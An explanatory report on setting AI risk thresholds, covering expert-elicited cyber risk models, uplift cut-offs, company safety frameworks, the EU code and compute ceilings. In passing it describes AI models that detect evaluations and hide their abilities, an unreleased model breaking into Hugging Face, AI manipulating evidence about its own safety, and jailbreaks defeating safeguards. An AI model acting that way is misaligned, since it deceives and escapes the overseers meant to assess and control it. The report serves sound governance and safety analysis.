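To estimate how risk changes with capability, Murray and colleagues measured capability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how quickly the fastest human team had solved each one. BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The researchers then asked specialists to estimate how much an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty would raise an attacker's chance of getting through each stage. They asked similar questions about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

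Risk analysts call this expert elicitation. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each quantity, the specialists gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. Covering the whole ransomware scenario would have required 50 estimates from each specialist, so the team skipped any stage that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time.

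The specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. But their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder, so it was greatest for the most capable AI, where a threshold matters most.

The specialists' stated confidence did not reliably show whose estimates were far from the group's average. Ideally, specialists would give wider ranges when their estimates were further from that average. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, and was 0.8 for one specialist and 0.08 for another. One person gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Agreement would not have proved the group right, since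 nobody yet knows the true values.

Nine specialists could not cover all nine scenarios, so the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts in the other eight. The team compared the two groups on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. An error that large is enough to change the safeguards in the invented example from 83% to none.

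The simulated experts also sometimes assigned a lower risk to an AI that could solve harder tasks, whereas the human estimates rose steadily with capability. With the simulated estimates, the estimated risk could pass a limit, fall below it and pass it again as capability grows, leaving no single capability threshold.

With the best AI available in October 2025, the risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk from amateur phishing rose most. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because neither benchmark tests whether an AI can write a persuasive message. The two decreases, in state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are partly a statistical artefact. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for AI tools hindering skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered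 the average.

Which of the four quantities contributed most to the changes varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts reasoned that criminals who save time may still not attack more often, because they fear the police or lack infrastructure.

The risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so they estimate the risk before safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards as a further factor, but left it out because even the most advanced AI models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks. They also assumed that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders and left out improvements in defence, so the estimates will be too high if defenders catch up.

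### Bayesian networks

Such an estimate needs revising whenever a new test result or attack appears. Murray and colleagues therefore arrange their estimates as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for each state of the nodes that feed into it. When someone enters the known state of one node, the software recalculates the probabilities for the others.

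In a hypothetical case, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that an AI can write attack software at an expert's level. Attacks succeed 3% of the time if the AI has this ability and 1% if it doesn't, so the expected success rate is 1.4%. The evaluators then run a test that an expert-level AI passes 80% of the time and a weaker one 10% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 67% and the expected success rate to 2.3%. If it fails, the figures fall to 5% and 1.1%. If the risk limit corresponds to a success rate of 2%, passing the test would put the AI over it.

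In the network that Murray and colleagues built, the first nodes hold the hardest task the AI can solve on each benchmark. To estimate the damage, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damage. Each round uses a single expert's values because a person who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. A regulator could raise the benchmark results one task at a time to find where the estimated damage exceeds a given limit. The researchers do not set a limit themselves.

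In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using such networks to monitor how close AI is to a risk threshold. They would combine benchmarks, reports of real attacks and expert opinion. They would treat an expert's estimate as a number of observed cases, with a larger number for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert puts a success rate at 10% and the modellers count this as 20 cases, the estimate starts at two successes in 20. If they then observe 30 real attempts, of which six succeed, the combined estimate is eight successes in 50, or 16%. The expert's original opinion matters less as real cases accumulate.

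Checking such a network is difficult because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with. The Berkeley researchers suggest several partial checks, such as asking whether the network includes every important route to the harm and whether its results agree with those of human testers. They also suggest feeding it earlier data to see whether it predicts known incidents. One possible test case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group.

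They acknowledge that the networks simplify a great deal and that both their structure and their numbers need regular review. Some of the available data may also be biased, since security companies can sell more products if a threat looks serious. The researchers prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random drawing described above, because they say the simulation typically needs established historical data. The contrast seems overdrawn, since Murray and colleagues run Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network and draw largely on expert opinion for the effects of AI. Both techniques make gaps in the evidence easier to see but don't fill them.

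### Cut-offs for uplift

A regulator that cannot wait for a full risk model can put a limit on uplift directly. Raman and colleagues, also at Berkeley, propose this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would treat an AI model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- It raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
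- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another important quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It brings a non-expert halfway to an expert's level, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

They justify these figures as a middle ground between two extremes. A cut-off at the smallest detectable effect would penalise developers for running sensitive tests, while one at the point where a novice performs like an expert would leave no safety margin. Raman and colleagues want a margin because tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and because people can get around nearly all current safeguards. The margin matters most for open-weight models, which others can modify and the developer cannot recall. They also cite Anthropic, which had used a 25-point rise in accuracy as a warning line and expert-level performance by a non-expert as its red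 line.

This is a reasonable argument for a cut-off somewhere in the middle, but not evidence that 25 points corresponds to any particular risk. In the invented biological attack, the AI raised the overall chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points but exceeded the limit sixfold. An AI that raised it by 25 points would be expected to cause one extra attack every two years. The cut-offs are more useful when evaluators apply them to single stages, as Raman and colleagues intend, because a small change in the overall chance of success can reflect a large change at one stage.

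Even then, the result can depend on how the evaluators report it. The invented AI raised the chance of completing a workable plan from 20% to 40%, a rise of 20 points, so it passes the 25-point rule. But if experts succeed 60% of the time, the AI has brought novices exactly halfway to expert level, so it fails the halfway rule. The production stage, where the chance doubled from 2% to 4%, would not trigger any of the cut-offs, although it contributes as much to the overall risk as planning does.

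Raman and colleagues also note that a developer can compare a cut-off with either the average uplift in an experiment or the upper end of its uncertainty range. Suppose a trial finds an average uplift of 15 points, with a range from 3 to 27, and the model passes on the average but fails on the upper end. They recommend more testing with a larger sample. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of the range. If the average stayed the same, the new range would be about 9 to 21 points, and the model would pass on both measures. A developer that uses only the average has less reason to pay for the larger trial.

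Their proposal for deception is more tentative than those for weapons. An AI that can tell when it is being evaluated could hide its abilities, so they suggest a threshold of 60% accuracy in distinguishing tests from real use, where guessing would score 50%. They acknowledge that this measure has an obvious weakness, because an AI that already knew the difference could choose to answer at random.

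### The false-precision objection

Raman and colleagues have doubts about starting from risk estimates at all. They argue that for rare or unprecedented catastrophes, such estimates rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line. The published cyber models support this argument. Readers may also mistake a figure like "0.6% a year" for a measurement, when it came from multiplying several guesses. More decimal places or a more elaborate network would make that mistake more likely.

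The usual reply is that every capability threshold already contains an estimate of risk, whether or not anyone has written it down. Raman and colleagues also accept this, citing earlier work by Campos and others. Suppose a developer in the invented example adds safeguards only once its AI doubles an attacker's chance of success. With two attempts a year and a starting success rate of 0.1%, the developer has accepted an added risk of up to 0.2% a year, twice the government's limit. If there are really 20 attempts a year, it has accepted up to 2%. The risk it has accepted depends on the number of attempts, even if it never considered that number.

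The same calculation applies to some real thresholds. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyberattack tasks, though the company later dropped the figure. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. If attackers put all their savings into more attacks of the same kind, harm could grow up to twofold before reaching OpenAI's threshold and up to tenfold before reaching Magic's. The companies may well have expected attackers to use the time and money differently, but that expectation is an estimate, and outsiders could only dispute it if the companies published it.

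This reply rebuts the view that a threshold in words avoids guesswork, but it does not show that a release decision should rest on a calculated number. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that specialists could identify where they disagree, for example on the number of attackers or the chance of breaking in, and then look for evidence on that point. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities, since an error that affects every scenario equally does not change how the scenarios rank.

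Giving a range instead of a single figure helps, and the Berkeley proposal for Bayesian networks relies on ranges as its main protection against false precision. But the range can be wrong too, as the weak link between the specialists' confidence and their distance from the group suggests. The safeguards that a cap requires also depend on which figure from the range it uses. Suppose three experts in the biological example estimate the added risk at 0.06%, 0.6% and 6% a year. If the cap uses the middle estimate, the safeguards must remove 83% of the risk. If it uses the average, 2.2%, which is dominated by the highest estimate, they must remove 95%. Two of the three experts think the AI exceeds the limit, so a rule that allowed at most a one-in-ten chance of exceeding it would block release until the safeguards removed 98% of the risk, enough to satisfy even the most pessimistic expert.

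## Safety levels: how safeguards step up with capability

Most developers set a capability threshold by describing an ability that would worry them, rather than deriving it from calculations like these. They then specify the safeguards a model with that ability must have. Each pairing of an ability with safeguards is a safety level, and models move to higher levels as they become more capable.

A company might set three safety levels for the risk of biological weapons. A model that gives a biology student no help beyond what is in textbooks needs only ordinary content filters. A model that could guide the student through making a known pathogen needs filters that withstand weeks of expert attack, and protection against criminals who might steal it. A model that could design a new pathogen also needs protection against foreign intelligence services. Setting these levels in advance lets the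 company know what it will have to build, without paying for protection against spies before its model requires it.

Most schemes treat security separately from safeguards on use. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its filters and account checks. Several schemes borrow a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, SL3 stops criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 withstands the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

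Schemes also differ in when stronger safeguards take effect. A rule that applies only on release doesn't cover a model that staff use inside the company before then, where someone could steal or misuse it. When AI speeds up AI research, most of the danger comes from internal use, so a release rule may never apply.

### Anthropic: from safety levels to strong arguments

Anthropic set the pattern in 2023 with its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

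Anthropic soon began to change the levels, according to the policy's changelog. At first a level described both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 the company redefined it as a set of safeguards only, so that a single dangerous ability could trigger stricter protection. It also decided that models able to copy themselves and survive on their own would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought that this ability, at the threshold it had first described, called for ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, because it had concluded that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups.

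Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to its model Claude Opus 4. Its earlier plans for that level, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in a history of the policy, had four layers of protection against misuse:

- checks on who gets access, with exceptions for vetted partners
- classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time
- slower, more thorough monitoring of the same material
- a procedure for patching newly discovered jailbreaks

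The company planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person's approval for access and by planting fake weights that would expose intruders.

Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the biological threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests) than from theft. That may well be right, but changing a standard so soon before having to meet it gives outsiders little reason to think the standard is fixed.

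Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, stopped listing the safeguards for future levels because Anthropic had come to see such lists as too rigid. The policy still uses the name ASL-3 for protections already in place. For each threshold, it now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make. For example, once a model can significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy suggests measures that will probably be needed, such as safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably, but doesn't prescribe a list.

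The change helps because a developer can complete every item on a list and still have an unsafe model, especially if it wrote the list before anyone knew how attackers would use the technology. A developer making an argument has to address the danger itself, but someone has to decide whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and would like third parties to judge. For Anthropic's own models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

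The argument is also part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its own plan can be much weaker. For models that could help create new kinds of biological weapon, it recommends raising security a full step, to roughly RAND's SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. For its own models, the company promises mostly to broaden its safeguards, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. It also promises to research the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers.

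Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, he points out that the company could always revise its policy and had said that it might drop key commitments if competitors made no similar ones. On this reading, Anthropic gave up less in version 3 than it appeared to, because its original promise was weaker than many people thought.

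### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase an existing danger, and one at Critical could create a new kind of danger. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, while a Critical one needs them during development. An internal advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, but management makes the final decision.

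The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague. It also objects that the threshold depends on AI automating attacks, because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it can replace them. The post finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. A company that agrees a model is High therefore still has wide discretion over what to do about it.

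In September 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it ran further tests before deciding.

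Some safeguards should apply during development, but a company can only test for an ability once the model has it. By then, some of the development that the safeguards should have covered is over. The company therefore has to apply stricter rules based on a forecast or a suspicion, well before it is sure.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November, but on 18 November it published safeguards for research, internal use and external release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Models are trained without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if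 monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures apply well before release, and an inspector could verify them more easily than a requirement for "robust" safeguards.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to AI that might undermine human control. The company tests models against lower alert thresholds to get some warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case before general release and recommends a RAND security level to protect the weights. For the AI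 research levels, it also reviews large-scale internal use.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 works back from catastrophic outcomes to the abilities that could produce them. It sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. A high-risk model significantly helps someone towards a catastrophe, and Meta will not release it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario in a way that Meta cannot mitigate, and Meta promises to stop developing it. The word "uniquely" makes the definition depend on marginal risk, so if a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's may not count as critical even though it is just as capable.

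xAI is unusual in setting numerical targets for a model's behaviour. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, before deployment. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief.

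An outsider could test both targets, which is not true of the targets in most frameworks, but neither is a limit on risk. If a model answered exactly 1 in 20 restricted queries at random, a person who tried 20 versions of a question would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. The harm would depend on what the answer contained and what the person could do with it. The honesty target is even looser, since a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still pass. xAI uses it to gauge the risk that people lose control of a model, but honesty is only indirectly linked to that risk, and a model that recognised the test could behave better during it.

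### The EU's tiers

Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI set their own tiers for each systemic risk. They must base the tiers on what their models can do, and may also include the models' tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company can define other criteria for accepting it.

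The company itself then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, gaps in its safeguards and changes in the model. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This rule covers more of a model's life than one that applies only at release.

The code is in tension with Anthropic's newer approach in two ways. It calls for a tier above the current model, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It also calls for measurable tiers, whereas Anthropic prefers arguments whose strength someone has to judge. Anthropic says it handles regulatory requirements in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) has done the same with a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the EU code and California's law, while the Preparedness Framework remains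 the basis of its approach. Google also signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

| Scheme | What it measures | What triggers a step | What the developer must then do | When it applies | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Abilities, how people use the model, and the pace of AI progress | One of four thresholds for capability or use | Carry out its own plan; a strong argument for safety is only an industry recommendation | Development and deployment | None |
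| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Abilities in three areas | High or Critical | Put safeguards in place that management judges sufficient | High: mainly deployment. Critical: development | Severity, but no probability |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Abilities in several areas | A Critical Capability Level | Prepare a safety case; security levels are recommendations | Mainly deployment, plus large-scale internal use for AI research | None |
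| Meta (February 2025) | Help towards specific catastrophes | High or critical risk | High: withhold release. Critical: stop development | Both | None |
| xAI (August 2025) | Answers to restricted queries, and honesty | A missed target | Improve the model or its safeguards before deployment | Deployment | Severity and behaviour targets, but no probability of harm |
| EU code (July 2025) | Abilities, with optional risk estimates | Tiers the company defines | Show that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Development, sale and use | Left to the company |

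### Help with biological weapons

Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen but cannot design a new one. Under Anthropic's policy, the model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons and needs the ASL-3 protections. OpenAI would rate the model High if it gave meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, and would need safeguards before releasing it. Google DeepMind recommends security at RAND's SL2, which should stop professional but opportunistic thieves, if the model's help would let attackers with low or moderate resources cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

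Meta would probably rate the model high-risk and limit it to a small research team until the safeguards worked. At xAI nothing would change, because the limit of 1 in 20 answers applies whatever the model can do. The EU code requires every signatory to assess the risk that a model will help with biological attacks, but the consequences depend on the company's own tiers.

The companies that set a capability threshold largely agree that the people to worry about have some training but lack an expert's skills. They disagree about what a new model should be compared with. Suppose a new model gives these people the same help as a free model released in 2025. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, so the new model still counts as High. Under Meta's definition, the new model can hardly "uniquely enable" an attack.

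The companies' policies differ more if a successor model can design new pathogens. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applies when a model can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whose scarcity now limits such programmes. In the policy's scenario, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities could use the model for the whole process, from design to release. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering of a biological weapon without human help. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's only level for biological weapons is set at a lower capability than these.

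Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that the new wording covers only models that replace scarce experts and excludes other routes to a weapon. For instance, a model might help a team that already has its specialists to work through ten times as many designs, which could make success much more likely without replacing anyone.

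Mowshowitz also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold. Anthropic's downgrade of the self-copying threshold in 2024 roughly fits this pattern. A company may have good reason to make such a change, since it learns more about a danger as models approach it, and a threshold shouldn't trigger expensive safeguards for no reason. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or has found the limit inconvenient. They could tell more easily if companies made such changes before getting test results for the model concerned.

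### Automation of AI research

AI that automates AI research poses an indirect risk, because other harmful abilities could arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define thresholds for automated AI research, but at very different points. Meta's and xAI's frameworks set no threshold for it. The EU code treats it as a source of risk, mainly because it could lead to loss of control.

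Anthropic's threshold has two alternative conditions. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is that AI progress is going twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation. "Twice as fast" means achieving in one year what would normally take two. If a normal year multiplies capability by G, measured as an "effective scaleup", then a year at double the rate multiplies it by

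$$G \times G = G^2$$

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scaleup of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate of progress has doubled when an 81-fold scaleup happens in a single year. An 18-fold scaleup, though twice the normal 9, is only about 1.3 times the normal rate of progress.

Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough either. If AI let them find twice as many improvements to algorithms and every one worked, algorithmic efficiency would rise ninefold in a year, but computing power would still only triple. The combined gain would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of progress at the normal rate. Anthropic clarified this distinction in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was ambiguous.

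In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to cover cases where progress would slow without AI's help. Suppose a year would now bring only a threefold scaleup without that help, but AI keeps the pace at ninefold, which equals two threefold scaleups. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold because progress is no faster than before. The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

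This makes sense if the concern is how much time society has to prepare, since that time has not shortened, but it makes less sense if the concern is oversight of the research. A company whose AI does much of the research may understand its own models less well, even if they improve at the same speed as before.

OpenAI's High level is reached sooner and its Critical level much later. A model counts as High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It counts as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, five times the normal rate would mean a scaleup of about 59,000-fold in a year. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 security for the level where AI has substantially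 accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and SL4 for the level where AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In August it reported that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the question for 11 weeks with access to confidential data. It found that Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but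 warned that this figure was uncertain.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private report implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a scaleup of about 76-fold, just short of the required 81, and probably no one can measure AI progress that precisely. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

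On 10 November Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." A document dated the day before had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one.

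The threshold is more useful when Anthropic acts on an expected acceleration, because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, and Anthropic says it has previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's judgment that the threshold has been met. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions prevented METR from passing on forecasts for future models. Declaring the threshold met brings extra duties, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, but a company about to list its shares may also gain from telling investors that its progress is speeding up.

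The extra duties are largely monitoring and research. Anthropic aims to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than outside participants in its bug bounty programmes do. Outside reviewers must examine its risk reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that on 30 November Anthropic added a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones.

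Its recommendations for the industry go further and call for a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. They also include having developers consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence for its own safety, since AI may have produced much of that evidence.

### Ladders and risk caps

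Most of these schemes limit how capable a model may become without certain safeguards. They don't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place, so they are not complete risk caps. Safety levels can still keep risk below a cap, but only if their designers set the levels with that cap in mind.

Safeguards stay the same within a safety level while models improve, so residual risk rises until the next level begins. Suppose a model at the start of a level would pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year without safeguards, and one just below the next level would pose 1 in 1,000. If the level's safeguards remove 90% of the risk, the residual risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as models improve. If the next level's safeguards remove 99%, the residual risk falls back to 1 in 100,000 before rising again. These safeguards would just meet a cap of 1 in 10,000. With a cap of 1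 in 50,000, models would exceed the limit once their risk without safeguards passed 1 in 5,000, even while complying with every rule of the level.

More users or more models can also raise the risk without triggering a higher safety level. A model with a thousand users has the same safety level as an equally capable one with a billion, though the more popular model gives attackers far more opportunities.

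The difficulty of estimating risk is a good reason to base everyday decisions on capability thresholds, which people can apply. It is a weaker reason to leave out the tolerated level of risk altogether, because without it nobody can tell whether a safety level takes effect too late or its safeguards are too weak. For example, two reasonable people could read very different limits into Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely".

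The assessment that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 shows how far the company schemes were from stating one. They scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%.

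Risk tolerance was one of the most widespread gaps. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that combined severity with probability, and they reported that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The companies also did not search systematically for risks outside their existing lists.

The scores are based on documents, so they don't show how well a company manages risk in practice. A company could ignore a good framework or manage risk carefully despite a vague one. The criteria also favour a quantitative approach, so a framework that relies on qualitative arguments will do badly on those that reward numbers. Murray, who co-wrote the assessment, also led the work on quantitative models of cyber risk. The frameworks have changed since the assessment, but Anthropic's rewrite, the largest change so far, did not add a tolerated probability.

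## Limits on computing power and on single actions

Limits on computing power and on single actions can apply before anyone has found out what a model can do, whereas a safety level takes effect only afterwards.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

The compute thresholds now in law don't stop anyone from training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 51*. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The developer may contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in this category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

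California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law requires advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a system for reporting critical incidents (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). The legislature also found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

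The Nvidia H100, a chip that several proposals use as a unit of computing power, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would take about 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10²⁶.

A threshold that only triggers duties can be somewhat wrong without doing much damage. If it is too low, some developers of harmless models have to write reports. If a hard ceiling is too low, nobody can build those models at all, and if it is too high, developers can still build the dangerous models it was meant to prevent.

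### Proposed ceilings

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended a global ceiling on training computation ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In *Taking control* (2025), Miotti puts it at 10²⁴ FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. He would let only a new international institution exceed it, in a secure facility devoted to safety research. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much higher training ceiling and adds a limit on how fast a finished system may run. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has gone furthest by drafting a treaty, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents article by article.

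| Proposal | Forbidden | Allowed with oversight | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the international institution | Training above a lower threshold, not yet specified, if the developer shows that it is safe | Monitoring of large data centres, perhaps through their hardware |
| Aguirre | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers must register | Reports of computation, later certified by the chips |
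| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training of existing models above 10²³ | Training above 10²² FLOP, if inspectors approve | Chip registers, inspections and monitored data centres |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. They set the training limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Under their proposal, people could keep using those models, many of which are free to download, but could not train them much further.

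No model had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025. His ceiling is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He thinks a compute limit would have to be quite low to exclude AI that could merely disrupt society, so he relies on strict legal liability and safety regulation to address that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) uses the same two ceilings for its prohibited top tier.

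The highest proposed ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, and none of the figures is derived from an accepted level of risk. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

### Counting chips and computation

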